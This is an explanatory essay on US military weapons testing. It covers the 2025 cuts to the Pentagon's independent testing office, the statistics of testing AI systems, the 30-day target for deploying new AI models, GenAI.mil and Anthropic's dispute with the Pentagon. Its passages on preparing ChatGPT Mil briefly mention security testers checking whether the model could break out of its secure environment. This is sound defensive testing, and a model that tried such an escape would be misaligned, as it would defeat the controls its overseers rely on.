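Weapons testing is supposed to uncover faults like the overheated antennas and missing data in the Mojave before troops encounter them in war. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) defines several kinds of testing that the Pentagon does. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers check whether the design does what they intended while they can still change it. Operational testing normally comes later, before full production or deployment. Ordinary users run the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it works in its intended role. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage its own weapons do.

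A system can pass developmental testing and still fail in the field. Engineers might show in a developmental test that a program correctly labels 95 per cent of a set of vehicle photographs. In an operational test, a sergeant would use the same program at night from a moving truck, with dust on the lens and a platoon waiting for an answer.

### The independent testing office

The armed services run most tests themselves. The testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees this work. It approves the operational test plans of major programmes, judges whether the testing was adequate, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The law requires operational testing before mass production, according to POGO, a watchdog group.

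Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). In 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, Congress put the office in charge of live-fire testing as well (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). At a 2025 hearing, Warren said the military had tried to cover up that a single Soviet missile could burn a Bradley's crew to death (Breaking Defense, *Senators question path ahead for culled Pentagon weapons testing office*, 2025). Officials who have spent years on a weapon have reasons to want it to pass, so Congress wanted someone other than the buyer to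 judge it.

According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office rated 89 of 167 systems operationally effective in the nine years to 2024, meaning that they could do their job in combat conditions. It rated 77 of 159 suitable, which covers reliability, safety and training, and only 40 of 132 able to survive the threats they would face. The office concentrates on large and important programmes, so these are not rates for everything the Pentagon buys. But about half of these systems fell short even after years of development. Finding faults also isn't enough if nobody repairs them. Testers knew that the Patriot software could mistake aircraft for missiles, but the fault was not repaired.

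### Why AI is harder to test

In a conventional operational test, testers put a version of the weapon close to the one troops will get through typical missions and write a report. The report stays useful for years if the weapon changes little and engineers understand why it fails, but both conditions are less likely to hold for weapons that use AI.

The number of possible situations makes testing difficult. Suppose a program must recognise ten types of vehicle in six kinds of weather, four kinds of light and five landscapes, with five degrees of camouflage. That makes 6,000 combinations, without counting differences in camera height or damage to the vehicle. Statisticians test a selection of combinations, varying several conditions at once to estimate the effect of each. The testing office promotes this approach, which is called design of experiments. It works well when fog makes every vehicle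 somewhat harder to recognise, but less well when a program can handle fog or snow alone and fails on one type of truck when both are present. Learned models can have such gaps without their makers knowing.

Performance can also fall sharply when conditions change. Maven's image recognition, for example, became much less accurate in bad weather. A commander planning a winter operation would not have seen that drop in a single average.

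Developers also update AI often, as Ukraine's makers of drone guidance software do. If an operational test takes six months to plan and run, its results could apply to a version that no unit still uses.

Finally, the result depends on the person using the system. Suppose that software mislabels 50 of every 1,000 objects. An operator with time to look might miss ten of those errors, while the same operator in a hurry might miss 40, which would make the error rate after human review four times as high with the same software. Testers therefore have to measure the person and the machine together, at the pace of real operations. Surveys are often the only way to learn about the operator's workload, fatigue and frustration, as DOT&E notes, but badly written ones produce poor data.

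### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a system has passed every one of *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, and after 300 it could be about 1 per cent. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if testers allow one failure.

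Even a low error rate can produce many wrong targets in a large campaign. A targeting tool that passed 300 test cases without an error could still have an error rate of 1%, which would mean 130 wrong targets in a campaign with 13,000 targets, like the one in Iran.

Good systems can also fail this rule. A system that fails on average once in 3,000 uses, three times better than the requirement, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need to fail only about once in 58,000 uses. A single failure in a long test is therefore weak evidence that a system is unacceptable, and officials who demand a perfect record may reject or delay a useful one.

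Trials can easily fail to be independent. A drone's camera can record 3,000 images in a couple of minutes, but they show the same road in the same light. If testers collect 3,000 images on 30 flights, and the software tends to get a whole flight right or wrong, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

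The calculation also applies only to the version tested and the mix of conditions in the test. Retraining can repair one kind of mistake and introduce another. Moving to a new theatre can do the same, even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a program errs on 0.1 per cent of vehicles in open desert and 5 per cent in snowy forest. If 95 per cent of the test cases come from the desert, the overall error rate is about 0.35 per cent. In a war where 80 per cent of the vehicles are in snowy forest, it is about 4 per cent, nearly 12 times as high.

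The old data still has some value after either change. The desert results still apply in deserts, and an update that only redesigns a menu probably doesn't change the recognition rate, though it may change what operators notice. But staff who understand the software have to show why the old evidence still applies, and the Pentagon was about to cut the staff of its testing office.

### The cuts of May 2025

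On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth's stated reasons were that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, that the change would save more than $300 million a year, and that the office's extra functions were hindering the rapid deployment of the best systems. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the decision returned the office to its statutory role and gave the services more trust, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*.

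The services have their own testers and another Pentagon office oversees developmental testing, so there is real overlap to remove. But Congress created the office that was cut to provide a second opinion from outside the services. The saving is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in their letter that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had not justified the cuts to Congress.

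Speed is the more serious argument. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026). His point was that when a weapon arrives late, soldiers have to fight with something worse. That is often true, and Ukraine's interceptor drones are a good example. But an undetected fault in a fielded weapon is also an operational risk, so the trade makes sense only if the benefit of the time gained outweighs the harm from the faults missed.

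Published figures for the size of the cut differ, mainly because they count different things.

| When | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 126 | Authorised civilian posts, in most press reports |
| Before the cut | 106 | Those of the 126 that were filled |
| Before the cut | 94 | 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to a defense official |
| May 2025 | 89 | Authorised civilian posts, adding up the rows of the auditors' table |
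| June 2025 | 30 | The same, after the cut |
| January 2026 | 45 | The same, after some rehiring |

The total of 126 comes from the briefing slides in GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026). The total of 89 comes from an appendix table in the same report, which lists posts by unit. GAO does not explain the difference of 37. The most likely reason is that the table leaves out some posts in units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times reports that two directorates disappeared, and the table has no row for the one that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

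Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives the figure of 106 filled posts. This may be higher than the official's 82 because it includes civilians on loan from the services, whom Hegseth's order sent back. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a cut of "more than 50%", but that figure includes military staff and refers to a fall in the total from 94 to 45. This total is unrelated to the 45 civilian posts of January 2026. For civilians alone, the initial cut was between 63 and 76 per cent, depending on the starting figure.

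The partial recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the unit that assesses cyber security had nine of its ten posts back. The unit for land warfare had five of its 19, and the one for air warfare had six of its 14.

### What the auditors found

The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, the number had stayed between 237 and 266. POGO reports a similar drop, from 251 to 152, apparently based on a different count.

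Not all of this was a loss, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In other cases, the office decided its oversight was no longer necessary. Nobody has published the number of programmes for each reason, and Warren and Norcross have asked what part the staff cuts played.

The office's decision in July 2025 to stop overseeing the AVCAD, a chemical weapons detector, looks premature. It did so because the detector's development had stabilised. But the manufacturer had rewritten the detector's algorithms to reduce false alarms, and DOT&E acknowledges in the same annual report that the programme had not finished retesting the changes. Soldiers were due to try the new version in the months after oversight ended.

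Each person had more to do even though the list was shorter. Before the cut, the office had between two and three programmes for every authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes and 30 posts it had nearly six, and with 45 posts it still had almost four. This is a rough measure, since some posts are administrative. The officers who assess programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps, which matters for military AI because jamming is a main reason for making drones autonomous.

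The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because an outside research organisation, the Institute for Defense Analyses, kept the data for them. A former senior defense official had warned DefenseScoop in May 2025 that the cuts could slow programmes and tempt the services to take shortcuts. The official also worried about the Pentagon's ability to test AI and autonomous systems.

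The biggest gap is in middle-tier acquisition, a procurement route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Its officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but they were not describing a known case. The services' own testers may well be examining many of the rest. The law does not explicitly put middle-tier programmes under the office, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should.

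GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but Military Times points out that GAO did not identify any weapon that had done so. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office that has stopped looking at a programme will not document its faults. The evidence would have to come from troops or from an accident.

Amy Henninger, a specialist in advanced technology, became the office's director on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. At her confirmation hearing she had promised to tell Congress the truth and to review the office comprehensively. By May the office had missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing. An analysis of its staff and workload was under way in June.

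On 30 July 2026 the office also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them. The concern is reasonable, because software can combine scattered details that are harmless separately. However, the reports were unclassified, other people had copies, and POGO has put them back online. Removing the links hides little from a foreign intelligence service, but it makes it harder for voters and smaller companies to learn which weapons work.

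### Testing that comes too late

The old system had failings, though critics of the cuts sometimes write as if it had worked well. GAO described these failings in a December 2025 review that it had largely finished before the cuts. It found that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from an average of ten years in 2019.

GAO disputes programmes' frequent claim that testing causes delays, and compares testing to a canary in a coal mine. Managers win approval with optimistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance, and the tests then show that the assumptions were wrong. With less testing, faults in the weapons would remain, and troops would discover them in battle.

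But the timing of tests does cause delay. Under the traditional approach, testing begins once the requirements and the design are largely settled, and operational testing usually waits for the first production models. A fault that would have been quick to correct in the design may by then require new parts for every vehicle. Some delays are purely bureaucratic. Air Force testers said that they had historically not shared their findings until someone signed the final report, so engineers kept building systems with faults the testers already knew about.

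GAO recommends changing how testing works, while Hegseth's order of May 2025 changed how many people oversee it. The two are compatible, and in November 2025 Hegseth also ordered a more adaptable approach to testing, which GAO has not yet assessed. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

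### Ways to test software that keeps changing

Bringing testers in at the start is the cheapest improvement. They can insist that the contract gives the government the manufacturer's data, and that the software records what testers will later need. Air Force officials told GAO that they had sometimes spent an extra year negotiating for data and computer models because nobody had asked for them earlier. Officials in nearly half of the programmes GAO examined had not consulted testers when they wrote their plan for buying the system. The evidence for the benefits comes mostly from leading companies that make complex products. GAO could not compare weapons programmes with and without these practices, because it found none in its sample that had adopted them.

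Simulation and recorded data make it practical to run large numbers of trials. The Army already models its vehicle ranges digitally and can run a test in weather that the real range doesn't have that day. If a person needs five minutes to score each case, 3,000 cases take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. That many trials is feasible for image recognition, but not for live firings of a missile that costs a million dollars a shot. Simulated results are reliable only to the extent that the simulation matches reality, and DOT&E reports that it rejected two planning documents in 2025 for lack of resources to check the simulations. Recent programmes for ships' electronic defences had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against.

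After an update, testers can save work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases. Suppose that both sort 20,000 vehicles into military and civilian and disagree on 200. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so people need to examine only the 200 disagreements to learn how the error rate has changed. If the new version is right in 150 of them and the old one in 50, the update fixes 150 errors and adds 50, a net reduction of 100. The update could still be dangerous if most of the 50 new errors were ambulances. This method suits the Pentagon's 2026 aim of deploying new AI models within 30 days. It cannot show how either version handles a situation missing from the recordings, so a move to a new region still requires new trials.

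Retesting needs a clear rule about which changes trigger it. The Pentagon has had such a rule for cyber security, where its policy requires repeated tests throughout a system's life. For most weapons, its policies did not require test plans to include repeated rounds of testing. The testing office's findings show the need for retesting. One reason it found tests inadequate in 2025 was that the version tested differed from the version fielded.

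Staged release gives a new version to a few units before the rest. If the new version mislabels one object in 1,000, a brigade that uses it 500 times in a month has a 39 per cent chance of encountering the error at least once. Six such brigades, with 3,000 uses between them, have a 95 per cent chance, and an early problem affects only those brigades instead of the whole army. A small release is informative only if someone has arranged to collect the results, and in ten of its 28 evaluations in 2025, the American testing office lacked enough data from early fielding and early tests for a full judgment.

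Monitoring in use would extend that collection to every unit. The testing office wants manufacturers to build diagnostics into their software to reveal faults early, and it plans to use data from a system's whole life. It has published no results from this plan. Automatic monitoring has already worked for some faults. On NGC2, for example, the Army's software cut off a faulty application. Monitoring is much weaker at catching wrong targets, because a computer can record that an officer accepted a recommendation but not whether the building was a school. People have to investigate a sample of strikes afterwards to find that out, and send their findings back to the testers.

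All these methods need skilled people. The testing office says judging AI requires experts in software integration and data analysis. It also says it plans to study which skills the Pentagon's testers lack after the recent cuts.

### Britain's safety cases

Britain has no exact counterpart to the American testing office. Its armed forces rely heavily on the safety case, a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. The team responsible for the system has to keep the argument up to date throughout the system's life.

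One advantage of a safety case for AI is that the team can update it when the system or its surroundings change. In a safety case for a drone, the team might argue that its software recognises people reliably, citing trials over farmland in summer. When the drone moves to a city or receives a new model, the team can see which parts of the argument depended on the old conditions and repeat those trials. An American test report can list the same limits, but nobody has to revise it after the test ends.

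A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Britain responded by setting up an independent regulator for military aviation. It regulates safety, so it does not do the American office's other job of telling legislators whether a weapon works.

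## The Pentagon's 2026 rule to deploy new AI models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, seven months after the Pentagon cut its testing office, Hegseth directed its digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the military to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. This target, set in the AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026), leaves testers very little time.

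The 30-day rule is a target for supply arrangements, and nobody has to deploy a model that fails its checks. But the target is also a main criterion for choosing future models, and the published text applies it equally to models that draft letters and models that help plan strikes.

Hegseth also listed obstacles he wanted officials to remove, including rules on data sharing, testing, contracts and the authorisation software needs to run on military networks. Air University quotes a speech in which he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that the law does not impose. It can't waive the legal duty to test a major weapon before mass production, but many other checks come from the Pentagon's own policies. The strategy contains no criteria for deciding when a waiver is safe.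 Hegseth asked officials to judge risks as they would in a war, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

He chose seven priority projects to set the pace. Swarm Forge looks for new ways to fight with and against AI-enabled weapons, Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Agent Network supplies the agents that scan intelligence for commanders. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence on foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years", while Project Grant concerns deterrence. GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial language models, and Enterprise Agents develops agents for office work. Each project has a single leader, reports progress every month and had to give its future users a first demonstration by 9 July.

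### Who decides that a model is reliable

On 5 June President Trump signed a broader order that also covers the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliable means that a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllable means that people can monitor and correct it.

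Kane and Chaudhry object in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the memorandum names no office to do this work and provides no money for it, yet orders agencies to deploy new models within a month. They are partly mistaken. The one-month target comes from Hegseth's strategy, while the memorandum asks for the most advanced models "without delay". The memorandum also gave the defense secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials had the same time to write a joint strategy on AI risks.

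Their objection still has merit, because a standard method doesn't determine whether a model is good enough. The memorandum doesn't make any one official responsible for deciding whether a particular model is reliable enough for a particular use. It also lets the government keep some of the methods secret, and makes a proposed AI test range depend on funding from Congress.

### How ChatGPT reached military users

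The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would follow, and engineers began work that month on a version for sensitive unclassified information. In June an OpenAI manager expected it to launch in early July (Nextgov, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). ChatGPT Mil arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement, which is nearly seven times the 30-day target. xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon had promised for early 2026, joined the same day (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

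The comparison is a little harsh. The 30 days run from a model's public release, and the official announcement doesn't name the model inside ChatGPT Mil, so its age at launch is unclear. A new supplier also needs much more preparation than an existing one. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defense official who called the process "arduous". Staff must find computing power, keep track of each user's security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the separate environment for the model, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

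Updates should be quicker because the environment already exists. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil in April as an upgrade, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

Officials have given no timetable for the individual checks. A rough estimate of what fits into 30 days, assuming that testers can start on the day of release, looks like this:

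| Check | New supplier | Update from an existing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Build a separate secure environment | No | Already done |
| Run automated security scans | Yes | Yes |
| Try to break in, or make the model break out | First round only | Mostly |
| Score answers to a prepared set of military questions | Yes | Yes, alongside the old version |
| Try it with ordinary users in realistic conditions | No | Short trial only |
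| Learn whether users stop checking its answers | No | No |

Scoring 3,000 answers would take one person about six weeks, or ten people little more than three working days, if the questions are already written. But this check is easy to skip under a deadline, because a model can meet every security requirement even if it invents regulations.

Thirty days seems reasonable for much of the work on GenAI.mil. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, and its users mostly handle planning, supplies and paperwork. Someone who asks for a summary of a travel rule can check it against the rule itself, but an officer who receives a wrong target recommendation may have no comparable way to check it, and the error could kill people.

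That distinction may weaken as the portal grows. By July, users had built more than 100,000 custom agents, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was considering moving the portal to higher classification levels, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). A model that passed checks as a writing aid would need new checks before it advised on operations.

### Users, demonstrations and suppliers

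Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said there were 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). In one week in September, the portal had more than 2 million users (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, but eleven weeks later the Pentagon counted just over 1.7 million people who had used the portal since its launch, according to Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Michael's figure was therefore probably also a running total.

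Even a reliable count of users would not measure how much time they save or how often a model misleads them. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that in early reviews, some staff liked the portal for memos and slides, while others doubted it could do much more or worried about invented answers. Under the strategy, future funding depends mainly on measures of use and of effect on missions. Use is much easier to measure, so managers have a reason to promote a tool whether or not it helps.

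Kane and Chaudhry go too far in writing that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrations and has made no statement about the projects' status. In late June, the Pentagon announced Agent Network as the second of the priority projects (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). It had also picked 25 companies from 133 applicants for a Swarm Forge event in Florida on 22–26 June (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). But neither the announcement nor the planned event shows that all seven projects had demonstrated working tools to their users by 9 July.

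On 1 May, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This makes it easier to replace a company that fails or withdraws its services, as Microsoft did with some of its services to the Israeli military. It also gives testers more work. If each supplier released four models a year, testers would have 32 to examine instead of four, and with 30 days for each, they would usually be testing two or three at once. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon has not added the evaluation staff or facilities to match.

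### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon plans to choose which drones and robots to buy based on how they perform in contests and combat. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," they wrote on 19 October in a letter reported by MeriTalk. Regional commanders would choose their own mix of equipment, since forces in the Pacific and Europe need different drones. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

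Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set the latest deadlines. The project had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. It must consult Congress about the command's buying powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

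Another Pentagon programme, Drone Dominance, already buys through contests called Gauntlets. After the second, in September, the Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, brought reusable bomber drones to a further contest in Michigan in November. One American company had built its prototype in two and a half weeks (Shephard, *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*).

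In a contest, companies have to fly a real drone, which is a big advantage over a written proposal. But a short contest can pick the wrong winner. Suppose one drone hits its target 70 per cent of the time and a rival 60 per cent. If each makes 20 attacks, the worse drone has about a 30 per cent chance of scoring at least as many hits as the better one. With 200 attacks each, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. On an order of 60,000 drones, choosing the worse drone would mean 6,000 fewer hits.

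Judges also have to decide what to test and score. If they score hits and cost but put no civilian vehicles on the range, a drone that can't tell a van from a troop carrier loses no points for it. Combat is a more realistic test, but Ukraine's experience suggests that units notice missed targets much sooner than wrongly chosen ones.

### What delay costs

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the average wait for a major Pentagon weapons programme to deliver its first capability had risen again, to more than 12 years. The auditors expect it to keep rising, because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. A programme that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and took 12 years would deliver in late 2034. According to Executive Gov, Stanley said that authorising software to run on military networks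 can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date.

GAO identified immature technology as one of the main causes of delay. Of 40 programmes that entered middle-tier acquisition, the Pentagon's faster route, between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, and some programmes ended without anything that troops could use. Buying a commercial language model avoids this cause of delay because the product already works. But a model that millions of people use to write emails may still be immature as a tool for military planning.

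Soldiers can die while they wait for equipment. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six Army reservists. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded, said the post was a group of trailers behind concrete walls meant to stop car bombs, and had no protection from air attack. A senior sergeant had told the troops that a counter-drone system was coming, but it never arrived, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Claims of Effective Defences Contrasted With Whistleblower's Account*. It is unclear whether anyone had formally ordered it. Two other soldiers said leaders had ignored a request for more medical support, according to CBS News' *Troops say Army ignored request for more medical support before deadly attack*.

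The Army disputes this account. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army's investigators concluded that "[e]very effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life". They said US forces were under their most intense sustained air attack since the Second World War, and that American and allied forces intercepted most of it but did not detect this drone. US Central Command called accusations of blatant disregard for the troops' safety "unfounded and inaccurate".

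A suitable defence may have existed. RMF24's *Pentagon zignorował zagrożenie z Iranu. Rodziny zabitych wojskowych chcą wyjaśnień*, a Polish summary of an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that American officers in Europe learned in autumn 2025 how Ukraine detects Iranian-designed drones with microphones and destroys them with cheap interceptors. The officers urged commanders to use these methods at bases in the Middle East. The Pentagon denies negligence. If the officers' account is right, commanders failed to send equipment already proven in combat. This strongly supports faster decisions and deliveries, but gives little reason to test less. The microphones would have mattered as much as the interceptors, since nobody had detected the drone.

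Sometimes it is right to field equipment before testing is complete. Suppose a new defence would prevent two deaths a month, and three more months of testing would reveal any serious fault. Waiting would mean six more deaths. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would kill 30 people before anyone corrected it, testing would save three lives on average, so the Army should field the system now. At 30 per cent, testing would save nine, and the Army should wait. The 30-day target does not vary with these risks.

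### The auditors' and critics' objections

Buying quickly works best when the buyer learns from each purchase. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them. Officials said their policies did not require it. If one office struggles to get test data from a supplier, another may therefore sign a contract with the same gap. The sample is too small to represent all federal AI buying, but the lack of a requirement applied across the Pentagon and is hard to reconcile with a strategy that treats the speed of learning as decisive. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to change its policy.

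The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, raises a broader objection in *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). The report warns that a rush without real safeguards or independent oversight could leave the military with unsafe systems that harm too many civilians. Toh and Ayoub argue that automation bias may keep human approval from preventing this. The inquiry into the Minab school strike supports that concern, but a slower schedule for adopting models would not have corrected the old database entry behind the strike.

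Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers had to go. They worry that haste could defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will stop trusting it and work around it. They cite a test in which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those figures come from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. Slow military testing would also produce outdated results.

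### Rivalry with China

Hegseth justified the rapid deployment by calling military AI a race in which "speed wins". In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer dismissed calls for slower AI development as "unilateral disarmament", Graham reported.

China's armed forces also buy commercial AI, from private firms as well as state-owned ones. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the military. Outsiders know little about how the Chinese military tests commercial models or how long it takes to approve them, so they can't tell whether a 30-day target would put the United States ahead of China, or whether China is cutting back on its own testing.

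Being first also matters less than using a technology well. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide which military wins the AI race, but that a military doesn't have to choose between adopting AI faster and using it responsibly. Kane and Chaudhry similarly consider broad use across a military more important than fielding the newest system first. A force that receives a model two months later but knows which answers to distrust could easily get more from it than a force that received it earlier. An enemy would also benefit from flaws that hurried testers missed.

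The Nation (2026) warns that American haste will accelerate an arms race. This is plausible, because each side can point to the other's speed as a reason to skip its own checks. Chinese analysts are paying attention. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes the American strategy's repeated emphasis on speed, but that is not evidence that China's military has changed its testing in response.

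Rivalry is a much better reason to end two-year authorisations than to require deployment within 30 days. Cutting an approval from two years to 90 days would save 640 days, while cutting it further to 30 days would save only another 60. Ordinary users could spend those 60 days trying the model on realistic work.

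## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

In the strategy that set the 30-day target, Hegseth also told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military had used since 2024, would agree only if it could keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. By March 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove Claude.

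### From contract to ban

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Their terms had included the two bans from the start.

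In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

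Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, noting that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

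On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, though government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. He formally designated the company under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

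### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. The designation challenged in California was made under a law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin blocked it in March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

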